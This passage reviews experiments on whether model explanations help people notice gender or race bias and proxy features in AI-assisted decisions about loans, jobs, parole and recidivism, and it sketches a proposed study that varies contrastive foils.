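In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked 350 people in the United States to predict whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. The loan records came from the lending website Prosper. The researchers added an invented gender to each record, so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women repaid on time. They also added a liberal arts college to each record. Some of the colleges were women's colleges, which made college a proxy for gender.

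Each participant had help from a model trained on these data. Some models used gender, and others used college. Participants saw whichever of the two their model used, along with five ordinary features such as the loan amount and the borrower's occupation.

Participants judged ten borrowers, answered a survey and then judged ten more. In each round, the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. The ratio of these rates, called parity, is 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The researchers calculated the same ratio for each participant's own decisions.

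Of the participants, 206 saw explanations alongside the predictions. The explanations were bar charts with one bar per feature. A bar pointed one way if the feature favoured "complete" and the other way if it favoured "late", and its length was the feature's value multiplied by the feature's weight in the model.

Between the two rounds, everyone learned that the model had failed the 80% test. About half of those with a college model also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others read only that models can discriminate through proxies, with the example of zip code as a proxy for race.

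The table shows how each step changed both participants' agreement that the model was fair across genders (on a five-point scale) and the parity of their decisions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Change | Fairness rating, gender model | Parity, gender model | Fairness rating, college model | Parity, college model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add explanations | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
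| Disclose the bias, without explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Disclose the bias and the colleges' link to gender, without explanations | – | – | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Disclose the bias, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Disclose the bias and the link, with explanations | – | – | −0.66* | +0.16* |

Explanations helped people see that the gender model was unfair, but had no such effect with the college model. With both models, explanations made people's decisions less equal. Participants who saw them accepted women less often, by 13 percentage points with the gender model and 7 points with the college model, while their acceptance of men did not change significantly.

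Explanations also raised accuracy by about 4 and 2 points, but the gain is misleading. The researchers had built a lower repayment rate for women into the data and used it to estimate the correct answers, so participants who copied the model's bias tended to score better.

With the college model, explanations and disclosure together improved both perception and decisions, but only compared with explanations alone. People who had explanations and both disclosures rated the model 0.46 points less fair than people who had neither explanations nor disclosures, but parity was only 0.03 higher, which could easily be chance. Disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm that the explanations caused.

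Participants' written comments suggest how that harm arose. Some people who saw no explanations relied on their own impression of a college, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. Among those who saw explanations, some adopted the model's assessment and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". One participant thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but could not tell from the charts whether the prediction was biased. Even after the disclosure, another wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

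Everyone in the study received at least the first disclosure before the second round, so there was no comparison group to show how much people would have changed after only practice and a survey question about fairness. Practice alone is unlikely to account for the improvement in parity, because parity did not improve significantly among people who received the same disclosures without explanations. The survey also asked which feature might have caused the bias, but the paper does not report the answers, so we know whether people thought the model was unfair but not whether they had identified college as the reason.

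### Suspicion without better judgment

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Two models made the same recommendations for all 14, so only the explanations varied. One model used job-related words such as "faculty" and "phd", and the other used words that predict gender. Participants saw one model's most important words highlighted in the text, or no highlights.

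The recommendations were wrong in six cases, always in line with stereotypes. They labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Highlights did not help people catch these mistakes. Accuracy was 59% without highlights, 57% with job-related words highlighted and 58% with gendered words highlighted, and the differences were not significant.

The highlights changed how fair people thought the model was. On average, people rated its fairness 3.53 out of 5 when they saw job-related words and 2.54 when they saw gendered ones. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a university's summary of the research, that people were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the recommendation when they saw gendered words.

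These overrides made the errors more equal between women and men. Without highlights, participants mistook women professors for teachers 19.3 points more often than men professors. Gendered highlights cut this gap to 9.7 points, because participants labelled more women as professors and more men as teachers, whether or not this was correct. Job-related highlights widened the gap. A proxy that looks relevant to the job could therefore do more damage than an obvious one, because readers have less reason to question it.

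The gendered vocabulary included "husband" and "wife", but also "dance", "art" and "engineering", which indicate gender less obviously. Showing people only the less obvious words would have been a closer test of hidden proxies, and the experiment does not show whether people would have become suspicious in that case.

In this study, showing gendered words made decisions more equal, whereas Goyal and colleagues found that explanations showing gender made them less equal. One possible reason is that the gendered model for biographies gave participants no legitimate reason to accept its recommendation. The loan charts also showed features such as occupation and loan amount, which gave participants other reasons to agree with the prediction. One participant accepted a prediction against a woman because so many of her other features counted against her.

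The influence of a biased model may also last. According to Goyal and colleagues, Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) studied bidding for rental housing and found that explanations led people to make less fair decisions, even after they could no longer see the model's predictions or explanations.

### When the explanation names race

A counterfactual can draw attention to a protected attribute more directly than a bar chart. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) compared four styles of explanation for a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The first listed the weight of every feature, the second gave reoffending rates for people with each characteristic, and the third described similar past cases. The fourth listed single changes that would reverse the prediction. For example, one defendant would have received the opposite prediction if he had been white.

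Each of 160 people rated the fairness of six predictions. The researchers made sure that changing the defendant's race would reverse two of the six. People rated these two as less fair than the others, and the difference was largest with the fourth style. However, the evidence that this style exposed the problem best emerged only when the analysis accounted for people's views on using race in such predictions. The style lowered fairness ratings among those who thought using race was wrong, but not among the third of participants who thought it was fair or had no strong view.

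The experiment also made the problem easier to find than it would be in practice. Changing race reversed the prediction in only 23 of about 1,000 cases, all very close to the threshold, so a random sample of six would usually contain none. In the other cases, a list of single changes that would reverse the prediction would leave out race even though the model used it, much as the loan applicant's closest counterfactual leaves out area.

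Race was an explicit input here. If Nolan's explanation had been that he would have received the opposite prediction in another district, readers would have needed to know the racial makeup of the districts to object on grounds of race.

### Looking for an unknown problem

An auditor may not know which feature to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a similar problem with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious signal, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, predicts the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection with the task. A proxy for race or gender need not be spurious in this sense, but a model can rely on a proxy or a spurious signal without its developers noticing.

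The researchers trained some models to rely on such signals and asked 200 people to assess classifiers of dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for the faulty models.

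| Explanation | Uninformed group | Informed group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap of important pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named visual concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants who were shown the importance of named concepts rejected the faulty models. Even they gave normal models a median rating of only 3, one point higher than the faulty ones. Someone has to name a concept before this method can test it, so it works best for people who already suspect a proxy.

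In tests on X-rays, heatmaps usually highlighted a hospital tag if the image contained one and the model relied on it. But they also often highlighted the tag when the model did not rely on it. For images without the tag, the heatmaps gave no reliable sign that anything was wrong. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to use images that contain the suspected signal, and to generate explanations for the class that the signal predicts.

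*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when the signal is unknown. It proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation detect such signals. But an explanation method could score well on this measure and still fail to alert a person who doesn't know what to look for.

### More detail, less suspicion

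*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) suggests that people also miss bias because accurate but irrelevant details can reassure them. The researchers built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass.

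The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates each. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and basic information about the model's origin. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy, and a third saw those statistics, charts of the candidate's characteristics and three similar candidates. People in the third group agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender. That share was lower in the other two groups, and nobody in any group worked out the full rule.

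The similar candidates show how reference cases can hide discrimination. Participants saw whether these candidates had passed the exam, but not what the model had predicted for them. Most of the Black men in the data had passed, so the comparison concealed that the model had predicted that all of them would fail. The researchers deliberately left out feature importance, so the experiment does not show whether a feature attribution would have revealed the rule.

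Another approach is to show people the bias itself. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of how much each feature contributed to the AI's bias. The researchers used random numbers in the charts to control how biased the AI appeared. For each participant, they measured the absolute difference between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole. This gap shrank at each step, and they concluded that the charts helped people decide more fairly.

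The number of decisions also doubled at each step, and that alone would shrink the gap. Suppose someone decides by tossing a coin for k candidates of each race. The average gap is then

(2k)! / (k! × k! × 4^k).

The table compares this with the reported gaps.

| Help received | Decisions | Reported gap | Gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| AI recommendations | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
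| AI recommendations and bias charts | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues say they checked for this problem with a simulation before the study and found no significant effect. But the reported gaps are so close to the gaps coin tosses would produce that they are little evidence that the charts reduced bias.

### Only one possible foil

None of these experiments shows whether the choice of foil affects people's ability to find a proxy. Most involve only two outcomes, so they allow only one foil. In the loan study, for example, "why late?" could only mean "why late rather than complete?"

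The bar charts in that study were already contrastive. The model was a logistic regression with two outcomes, so the features' contributions add up to the margin between them, and each bar showed how much a feature contributed to the choice of one outcome over the other. The charts showed college's contribution against the only available foil, but people did not see the model as less fair until they learned more. This is good evidence that contrast alone is not enough when readers do not know what the proxy stands for.

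It does not show whether contrast helps when there are several foils and some hide the proxy. Buçinca and colleagues varied the foil in a task with seven options, but they measured learning rather than bias detection.

### An experiment that varies the foil

The three-class loan model would suit such an experiment because area affects the contrast with only one of the two foils. Participants would act as auditors and examine a dozen declined applications, half from each district. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of five conditions: no explanation, the ordinary explanation of the score for Decline, the same explanation after the lender subtracts area from all three formulas, a contrast with Review, or a contrast with Approve. For applicants in area 1, only the ordinary explanation of the original formulas and the contrast with Approve would show that area counted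 against them.

A randomly chosen half of each group would learn what share of each district's residents belongs to the protected group. The other half would read an equally long but irrelevant description of the districts. Comparing the two halves would separate the effect of the disclosure from the effect of practice.

Several comparisons would be informative:

- **Approve as the foil, compared with the ordinary explanation.** Both give area 1.0, so if people find the proxy more often with the foil, the contrastive form itself must help.
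- **Approve compared with Review.** This would show how much the choice of foil matters to a reader.
- **Approve compared with the rewritten formulas.** This would test whether a foil protects auditors from a lender that hides the proxy without changing any decision.
- **With and without the facts about the districts.** If hardly anyone finds the proxy without these facts, auditors need population data more than they need a better explanation.

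The researchers should first ask participants an open-ended question about whether the lender treats any group unfairly and which feature is responsible, because a low fairness rating alone would not show that someone had found the proxy. Participants should then decide some new applications, because people may notice a bias and follow it anyway. Everyone should make the same number of decisions, to avoid the problem with the parole study.

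Each participant would also examine a second lender whose formulas replace area with its average, 0.5, so that the applicant's district has no effect. Blaming area for this lender's decisions would be a false alarm. The order of the two lenders should be random, since the first could make people suspicious of the second.

The experiment would need many participants. Suppose 30% of people find the proxy with one explanation and 45% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

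(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 160

people, or 1,600 across the ten groups. A further group could choose their own foil, which would show how often auditors think to ask about approval when nobody suggests it.
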